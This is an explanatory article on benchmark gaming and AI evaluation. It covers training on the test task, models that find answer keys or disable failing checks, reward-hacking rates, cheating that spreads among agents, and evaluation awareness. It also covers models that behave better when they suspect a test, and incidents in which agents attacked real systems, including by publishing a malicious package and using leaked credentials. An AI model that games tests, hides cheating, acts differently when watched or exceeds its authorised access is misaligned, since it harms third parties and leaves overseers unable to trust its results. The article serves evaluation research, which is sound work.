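A high score can bring a developer customers, investment or permission to release a model, so developers have a reason to raise it, sometimes in ways that leave the model no better at the work. Economists have studied the same problem in credit scoring, school testing and web search. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) describe people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push the action higher. A pupil's natural action might be the mark they would get without coaching. Observers see only the final action, which depends on both traits. As the stakes rise, the final action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

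A much simpler model than Frankel and Kartik's shows why. Let an AI model's score be

S = η + mγ,

where η is the score it would get without gaming, γ is its gaming ability (or its developer's), and m is the pressure to game. Suppose η and γ are independent and have the same variance across AI models. The variance of S is then 1 + m² times the variance of η, so the share due to η is 1/(1 + m²).

| Pressure to game (m) | Share of score variance due to η | True lead to expect from a 10-point lead | Chance that the higher scorer has the higher η |
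|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 points | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 points | 75% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 points | 65% |

The last two columns also assume that η and γ follow normal distributions.

If every model has the same γ, gaming adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking and the gaps between models do not change. The scores are still too high, which can mislead a regulator who needs to know whether a model's η is above 60. Unequal gaming can also change the ranking. Suppose model A has an η of 60 and a γ of 2, while model B has an η of 55 and a γ of 10. Without gaming, A leads by 60 to 55, but when m is 1, B leads by 65 to 62.

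It also matters whether η and γ are independent. If the most capable models are also the best at gaming, the ranking may still be correct despite heavy gaming, but it may not be if weaker developers game harder to catch up.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. A benchmark that only a few researchers follow may become less useful to them once customers start choosing models by it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) argues that decision-makers should commit in advance to giving such data less weight than would otherwise seem best. Without that commitment, they would be tempted to use the scores fully once they arrive, and developers who expected this would game more.

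### Preparing for the test

A developer can prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the questions, for example by adding practice questions in the same format to the training data, or by choosing the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not consider it malpractice, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

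To measure its effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 openly available models released before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to report such practices. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of multi-step mathematics. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

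After the extra training, scores still rose steadily with the computing power used to train each model, so practice does not seem to have hidden real differences by bringing all models close to the maximum score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap by training copies of some older models on the practice material. The copies then led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups on the material reduced the lead to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

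The newer models led probably because they had become better at picking from a list of options, rather than because they had memorised the questions. The evidence comes from two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, whose usual versions do not show the model a list of options. The evaluator instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on these versions, but when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led on both versions.

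Whether this counts as gaming depends on which property the score is meant to measure. The newer models' lead on MMLU was a poor guide to how much more they knew, because skill at answering multiple-choice questions is not knowledge of law or chemistry. GSM8K is less clear, because practising mathematics problems may make a model better at mathematics. The higher score would then reflect a real ability, though older models could acquire it with a little extra training.

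In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it on that benchmark. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks then put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

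Much of the disagreement between benchmarks may therefore come from uneven preparation rather than different abilities. After equal training, a single factor explained 86% of the variance in scores. Zhang and colleagues also found that how well a model predicted ordinary text before the extra training was a good guide to its benchmark results afterwards, so the new rankings seem to reflect something the models already had rather than an artificial similarity created by training them on the same material.

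The method needs practice questions and permission to train the models, and the largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters. It also measures how well a model can perform after this training, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt the model but less useful to a customer who will use it as released. The method could also fail for propensities, because training every model to give honest answers before testing its honesty would change the property under test.

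### Finding the answer during the test

A model can also game a test while taking it. In March 2026, Anthropic published a report about its model Claude Opus 4.6 taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the questions were so specific that the model suspected it was taking a benchmark and guessed which one. It then found the answer key and used it.

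This is gaming but not contamination, like copying a fix from a project's commit history. It is an unusual failure because finding the key took the same research skills that BrowseComp tests. The model's success was evidence that it could search well, but not that it could answer questions that had no key.

The leaked answers had a small effect on the model's overall score. In a correction to the model's system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic describes an improved detector that flagged 11 more problems that a multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still got eight of the 11 right, so most of these answers did not depend on the leak. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by nearly 0.9 points. Claude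 Sonnet 4.6 got only five of its 11 flagged problems right on the second attempt, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%. Repeating a test without the leak is a good way to measure what the leak contributed, but it works only for the cases that the detector finds, and Anthropic's first detector had missed all of these.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation records for similar cases in 2025. It distinguishes between solution contamination, where an agent uses information it would not have in the real situation, and grader gaming, where an agent satisfies the automated grader without doing the task.

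On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, CAISI found that GPT-5 solved a challenge with the help of solutions posted online in three cases, and o3 did in one. Among 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved two by reading a later version of the code. o4-mini passed five, worth one percentage point, with changes that would not have worked as real fixes. In one, it disabled the failing check instead of correcting the bug.

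One loophole can raise a score much more on a small test. CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit a particular security flaw, for example to make a server stop responding. In one such task, GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with endless random data instead of exploiting the flaw, and the grader counted this as a success. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, so a model that always passed one this way would gain nearly 7 percentage points.

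Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, but attempts were common. All 14 models in one analysis tried at least once to guess the secret string in a Cybench challenge, and none succeeded. CAISI used a language model to search the records, and people confirmed the successful cases, so it may have missed some.

NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule and did not understand that it was doing something wrong. This definition is sensible for measurement, because an unintended solution distorts the score even if the model made an innocent mistake. But a high rate of cheating in this sense is not enough to show that a model tends to deceive. NIST also points out that loopholes penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. Such unequal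 gaming can change how models rank.

### How often do models cheat?

Researchers have started to measure cheating, usually called reward hacking, directly as a propensity in its own right. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests of models' computer hacking ability. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat at least once, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target.

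An automated monitor detected the attempts, and AISI treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some. Asking the models instead would have been unreliable, because they did not always admit to an attempt and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often contained no mention of the cheating.

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports much larger differences between models. Its reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

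Gray Swan keeps its questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. But 25 scenarios are too few to separate the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.8%, which is what a model would get if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 1.1%, and that difference is too small to rank the two models. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

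Gray Swan's definition is also broad. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is bad behaviour but quite different from looking up an answer key, and a model might do one and not the other. The rates from Gray Swan and AISI are therefore not directly comparable.

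A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much cheating inflates a model's other scores. An attempt raises a score only if it works, nobody catches it, and the model would otherwise have failed the task. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks, half of its attempts succeed unnoticed, and it could have solved 60% of those tasks honestly. If failed attempts don't lower its score, cheating adds 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing its ability estimates and, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected them, but it says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

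*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures the inflation more directly by comparing the score an agent can see and influence with a protected reference score. In the simple model above, the difference between the two scores would be an estimate of mγ.

It is still unclear whether more capable models cheat more, which would determine how much cheating distorts rankings. NIST cites an experiment by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend in its own tests and suggests that training methods matter as well as capability. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate is consistent with this, since it is one of the most capable models.

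### Why a cheating rate is not a fixed trait

Cheating depends partly on how hard the honest solution is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models almost never used the shortcuts on the standard tasks but did so more often on harder versions. Simple changes to make the environment more secure cut the average cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing task success. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. In relative terms, the fall is as large as the difference between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though only the environment changed.

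A model's cheating rate can also depend on what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing special code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Some agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected.

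These are the results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| As above, but with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |

An evaluator who tested this model on its own would conclude that it seldom cheats, but this would be badly wrong for a team in which one cheat had got through. A single sentence could also greatly increase cheating, even without an example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

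An agent that sees an accepted cheat may copy it because the method works or because its acceptance suggests that it is allowed. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it much more often when it was labelled "accepted", so apparent permission matters. But most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", so having a working method probably matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

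Cheating partly carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem also cheated on a second problem, where the record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had been empty, and 39% when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of agents in three rounds. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

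Models still behaved differently in the same situation. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks involved a test that honest code could not pass, which probably tempts models to cheat more than most real work does.

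Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheats can also arise and spread without being planted. The news site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a hole in a simple proof checker, fake solutions to all the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents checked the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without human prompting.

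When agents can see each other's work, their results are also not independent. A hundred cheating agents might all be copying one discovery, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence about the model, just as counting judges' votes separately does when their errors are correlated. It would be more useful to report the cheating rate together with the conditions, such as what the agent knew about the grader and whether it had seen anyone cheat.

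### Changing a question to expose a shortcut

Vaid changed only the label on a cheat to find out what agents were responding to. Evaluators can also change one thing at a time in test questions. If they double the price of every item in a word problem, the total should double too, and a model that has memorised the original answer may repeat it. But a model that ignores the problem and always answers "12" would also give the same answer both times, so this change alone cannot distinguish the two.

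*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) works out how many changes an evaluator needs. In its experiment, a model estimates the speed of a droplet from a video of it falling past a ruler. The speed is the product of three inputs: how far the droplet moves in pixels, how many millimetres each pixel represents according to the ruler, and how many frames the camera recorded per second.

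The researchers could make three changes. They could relabel the ruler so that each mark stood for a different length, resize the whole picture, or state a different frame rate in the prompt. If they double each quantity, the estimated speed should change as follows:

| What the model does | Ruler's stated lengths doubled | Picture size doubled | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | Doubles | Unchanged | Doubles |
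| Ignores the ruler | Unchanged | Doubles | Doubles |
| Ignores the frame rate | Doubles | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Always gives the same answer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Doubling the picture size should not change the correct answer, because the droplet spans twice as many pixels but each pixel represents half the distance. A model that always gives the same answer therefore passes that test. Relabelling the ruler reveals that model's failure, but does not distinguish it from a model that ignores only the ruler. Using all three changes together distinguishes the four cases.

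To prove this for any number of inputs, Khanbayov and colleagues assume that a model's answer is proportional to

v₁^θ₁ × v₂^θ₂ × v₃^θ₃,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the inputs and each θ measures how strongly the answer depends on one of them. A value of 1 is correct here, and 0 means that the model ignores the input. If an evaluator multiplies the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, the ratio r of the new answer to the old one satisfies

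log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃.

Each change gives one equation in three unknowns, so the evaluator needs three changes that give independent equations. Relabelling the ruler by a factor of ten instead of two does not give another independent equation, because it only multiplies the same one by a constant. In general, checking that a model uses all n of its inputs takes at least n changes.

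An evaluator also needs to know the blind baseline, which is the score a model could get without using the input. In part of the experiment, the model had to report the ruler's scale, and the researchers showed the ruler equally often at its original scale, half that scale and double that scale. A model that ignored the ruler and always gave one of these values would be right a third of the time. A score of 30% would be no evidence that a model could read the ruler, although it might look like partial success without the baseline.

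The three models in the experiment scored at or near zero, well below this baseline. Each tended to give one of a few round numbers that never matched the ruler. None could be distinguished from the same model told to ignore the video. For the one model that faced all three changes, different relabellings of the ruler implied different values of θ, so its behaviour did not fit the assumed formula. The experiment used only one task and 27 clips, so it is weak evidence about how well models read instruments in general.

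The formula applies to numerical answers and will not fit most tests, but those tests can also include too few changes. For example, a model that always gives the same verdict would pass a moral test that changed only irrelevant details.

Testing more changes can show which inputs affect a model's answers, but not why the others have no effect. Khanbayov and colleagues point out that a model that never learned to read a ruler would produce the same results as one trained to ignore rulers. A developer who knew which changes to expect could also train a model to respond correctly to them, even if it still relied on a shortcut in other cases.

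## What can tests show about a model that behaves differently when tested?

An AI model could pass every test and still behave badly after release if it recognizes tests and behaves differently during them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether or not it says so. Claude Opus 4.6 showed this awareness when it guessed that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark.

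### Different models, same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the example of an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. Three different agents would cross safely in every test. One avoids lava everywhere. Another navigates by the guardrails and blunders without them. The third tries to save steps and takes a risky shortcut wherever it sees few guardrails.

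Santos-Grueiro's theorem is a general version of this example, with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of situations.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on signals that tend to accompany testing, such as the format of a prompt.
3. There are two possible models that behave identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

If all three hold, no test confined to those situations can tell the two models apart.

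The probability of any recorded conversation is the product of the probabilities that the evaluator sends each message and that the model gives each reply. The evaluator's probabilities do not depend on which model is answering, and the third assumption makes the reply probabilities equal for the two models. Every possible record therefore has the same probability under both models. Any rule for telling them apart can use only the records, so it will reach each verdict equally often for both.

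The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the second, because two models that ignored every sign of testing but differed on a single untested question would be just as hard to tell apart. The second assumption does explain why more testing may not help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations. An evaluator who samples 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of catching it. But if the model behaves well whenever a conversation looks like a test, the evaluator could run a million tests and never catch it.

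The theorem also leaves open how likely such a model is, and the value of a clean result depends on that. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 70% chance that a model behaves well everywhere, 25% that it misbehaves openly, and 5% that it misbehaves only when nobody is testing it. A long test would expose open misbehaviour, so after a clean result the probability that the model behaves well everywhere is 0.70 / 0.75, or 93%. If the 25% and 5% were swapped, it would be 0.70 / 0.95, or 74%. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests are informative in this way, narrowing the possibilities to a class of models that all behave well under test.

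Several teams have deliberately trained models to behave well only under test. Santos-Grueiro, for example, trained a small open model to comply when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to act differently when the signal was only implied. These experiments show that standard training methods can produce such behaviour, but not that they often do so by accident.

Cases where the difference in behaviour arose by accident are better evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat evaluations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, although nobody had trained it to treat the two settings differently.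 The model would have passed an evaluation that used only chat tests, without needing to recognise that it was being tested.

### How far can behaviour differ between test and use?

A model's behaviour can depend on whether it is being tested only through something the model can observe. This puts a limit on the difference. Suppose tests and real conversations are equally common, and let c be the best accuracy anyone could reach in telling them apart from the model's inputs. The model takes some bad action at a rate of t in tests and u in use. Someone who saw only the model's actions could guess "use" after a bad action and "test" otherwise, and would be right with probability

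½u + ½(1 − t) = ½ + ½(u − t).

The actions cannot carry more information about the setting than the inputs did, so this cannot be greater than c. It follows that

u − t ≤ 2c − 1.

If nobody could do better than 55%, the bad action can be at most 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests.

Santos-Grueiro derives a similar bound from information theory:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the model's inputs and the setting. A signal that identifies the setting correctly 55% of the time carries about 0.005 nats, which again limits V to 10 percentage points. The bound allows any difference once I reaches 0.5 nats, and a signal that is always right carries 0.69 nats.

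The bound gives test designers a clear target of making tests hard to distinguish from use. But this target is very demanding if the behaviour is dangerous. Suppose a model never takes some action in tests. To conclude from this alone that it takes the action in fewer than one in 1,000 real conversations, an evaluator would need to know that no one could tell tests from real conversations with more than 50.05% accuracy.

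Current tests are much easier to spot than that. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish honesty-test prompts from messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Given one random prompt from each set, the probe at each model's best layer could tell which was which more than 70% of the time. The two sets also differed in topic and style, so the probe may have picked up those differences rather than any idea of being tested. This doesn't affect the bound, because a model could also use topic and style to recognise a test.

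A probe can show that some signal distinguishes tests from real use, but it can't rule one out, because a more capable model may find a signal that the probe missed. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real users' conversations, but few of those will contain the rare and dangerous situations that safety tests are for.

### The evaluation differential

If behaviour does differ, the obvious thing to do is measure the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues call it the evaluation differential. It is

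ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in contexts that look like tests and P_D is the rate on the same tasks in contexts that look like deployment, meaning ordinary use. For bad behaviour, a negative differential means that the model behaves worse in use. The grader has to apply the same standard in both contexts, or a change in grading will look like a change in the model.

A model's average score across test-like and ordinary contexts cannot reveal the difference in its behaviour between them. Suppose one model follows a safety rule every time in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while a second follows it half the time in both. If half the contexts are of each kind, both models average 50%, but the first has a difference of 100 points and the second has none. Reporting the two rates separately would fix this, but it is harder to build contexts that the model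 treats as ordinary use. If it treats those as tests too, the measured difference will be too close to zero.

In Vishwarupe and colleagues' own example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a developer claims that it will do so in no more than 10% of cases in use. Other evidence puts the differential at −20 points. The rate in use is then

P_D = P_T − ED = 5 − (−20) = 25%,

which is well over the limit. The claim would hold only if the differential were no lower than −5 points. The formula simply rearranges the definition, so everything depends on how good the estimate of the differential is. If an audit put it at −2 points with an interval from −8 to +4, the rate in use could be anywhere from 1% to 13%, and the claim would remain unproved.

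Some conclusions are safer than others:

| Claim based on a test | What happens when we know the differential |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | It stands, because the model has done it, but the test alone does not tell us how often it would happen in use |
| The model does this 5% of the time | It holds for tests. If we know only that the model behaves worse in use, 5% is a minimum |
| The model will do this at most 10% of the time in use | It fails if P_T − ED is above 10% |

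A test can also set a maximum for how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use. If the test tempts the model more than ordinary use would, the bad behaviour should be more common in the test. But a blatant temptation may also be easier to recognise as a test, which could make the behaviour less common. Without evidence about which effect is larger, the test rate is neither a maximum nor a minimum. Vishwarupe and colleagues call a claim undetermined when nobody can estimate the differential, either because the auditor lacks access or because the task has no counterpart in ordinary use.

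A model can behave differently when tested without recognising the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by AISI in which a model's measured sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. Behaviour can also depend on a setting, such as whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions on other subjects. When it could reason first, the model answered no worse than one trained only on correct advice, even if three quarters of its own training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often switch reasoning off to save money, so a model could pass its tests with reasoning on and then be used without it.

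### How often do models recognise tests?

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. AISI's tests of two Claude models show that this measure can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's figures from an Anthropic system card.

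| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model seems less aware if we look only at the first row. The question behind the second row may prompt a thought that the model did not have while it was working, but the second row is enough to show that a model can voice awareness less often without being less aware. Donnelly and colleagues treat spoken rates as a lower bound on awareness.

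Anthropic therefore also looks for unspoken awareness in its models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. The summary also breaks the results down by turn:

- 83.0% of turns showed no awareness, and 9.4% were unclear.
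- 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal activity.
- 0.8% showed it only in the text.
- 0.3% showed it in both.

Reading the text would therefore have missed about 96% of the turns with a clear internal signal. But the internal method found no clear signal in nearly three quarters of the turns where the model openly mentioned a test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. The rate was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Suspicion alone does not count, so the 43% is not directly comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how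 much. A reader would need that information to estimate an evaluation differential.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Outside Anthropic, the rates tend to be low. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 reasoning models mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no spoken awareness in most open models, and reports that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Adding lifelike names and email headers to an absurd task may therefore do little to reduce awareness.

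Models seem to show signs of test recognition more often in tests than in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues report Anthropic's results from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. It found these signs in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. If the tool is accurate, the models can distinguish at least some tests from real use, which they must do to behave differently when tested.

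It is hard to know how accurate such tools are. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then used the symbol to check linear probes and two other ways of reading internal activity, but not Anthropic's tool. None of the three could reliably predict when the symbol would appear, although the setting was fairly easy. The model marked nearly all the questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but only 5% of the requests in HarmBench, a safety test, so it may have learned to spot exam questions better than safety tests.

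Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's score with the amount of spoken awareness, prompt by prompt, in their six models, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no spoken awareness, and with so few exceptions even perfect agreement would produce a correlation of only about 0.4, so 0.19 is less negligible than it looks. However, random directions did nearly as well, and for four of the six models they did better.

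### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model might recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. To find out whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes too.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, edited models' written reasoning. According to accounts of the study by Vishwarupe et al. and Donnelly et al., the models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added it. OpenAI had also trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert actions but made the models more aware of their situation. That awareness may explain some of the reduction.

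An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it does not. Before training it recognises 20% of tests, so its overall rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.4%. After training it recognises 80%, and the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6%. That is a drop of about two thirds, but the model behaves no better in either situation. In real use, if it never suspected a test, it would act covertly 20% of the time both before and after training.

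Anthropic found something similar by altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), suppressing the model's spoken awareness of being tested made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) used the same approach on open models and also found significant effects on safety, but their size and direction varied between models.

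By contrast, a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models and found, according to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, at most small effects on the answers. Deleting a statement may leave the model's recognition of the test intact, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because OpenAI and Apollo Research also edited written reasoning and did see a change. The difference more likely comes from the models or the tasks. A model has less room to change its behaviour when answering a question than in a long task where it can break a rule and hide it. Kaplan also cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently, so one model's result may be a poor guide to another's.

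peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two successive Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%.

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, without changing the model's view of whether it was in a test. But Fable 5.2 had cheated in almost none of the runs in most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark, and then did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws. The low rate on tasks built to tempt it may therefore say little about how it behaves elsewhere.

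Because the evidence is mixed, evaluators have to decide what to do when a model keeps remarking that it is in a test. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said it was being tested often enough to make the results unreliable. The evaluator was too cautious if the model was like those Knecht and colleagues studied. But the evaluator had no estimate of the differential for that model, so a clean result would not have settled how the model behaves in use. Any bad behaviour the evaluator saw would still have been worth reporting, because it would have shown that the model can misbehave even when it recognises a test.

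Kaplan used an easier check, comparing results on the questions that looked most like tests with results on the rest. The results did not differ, which is mildly reassuring, but the check would not detect a model that recognised every question as a test.

### When the "simulation" was real

A model may behave better because it recognises a test, but it may also behave worse because it thinks it is in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases of worse behaviour, in which models attacked real systems while working on what they had been told was an exercise. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a secret piece of text. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

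In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' remarks that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. One reason was a test in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, while during the incident the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1%.

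Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with edited evidence. Adding stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays. A change in what a model says about its situation is therefore poor evidence that its behaviour will change.

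Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different cues. It had come across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and its reasoning acknowledged that the company's website was real. Anthropic replayed this incident too:

| Change to the transcript | Share of replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
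| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In most of the cases in the 23%, the model only read data. Its behaviour seems to have depended on whether it judged the attack to be authorised, and hardly at all on whether the target was real. An evaluator who varied only the realism of the test would have found almost no difference in behaviour and missed the effect of perceived authorisation.

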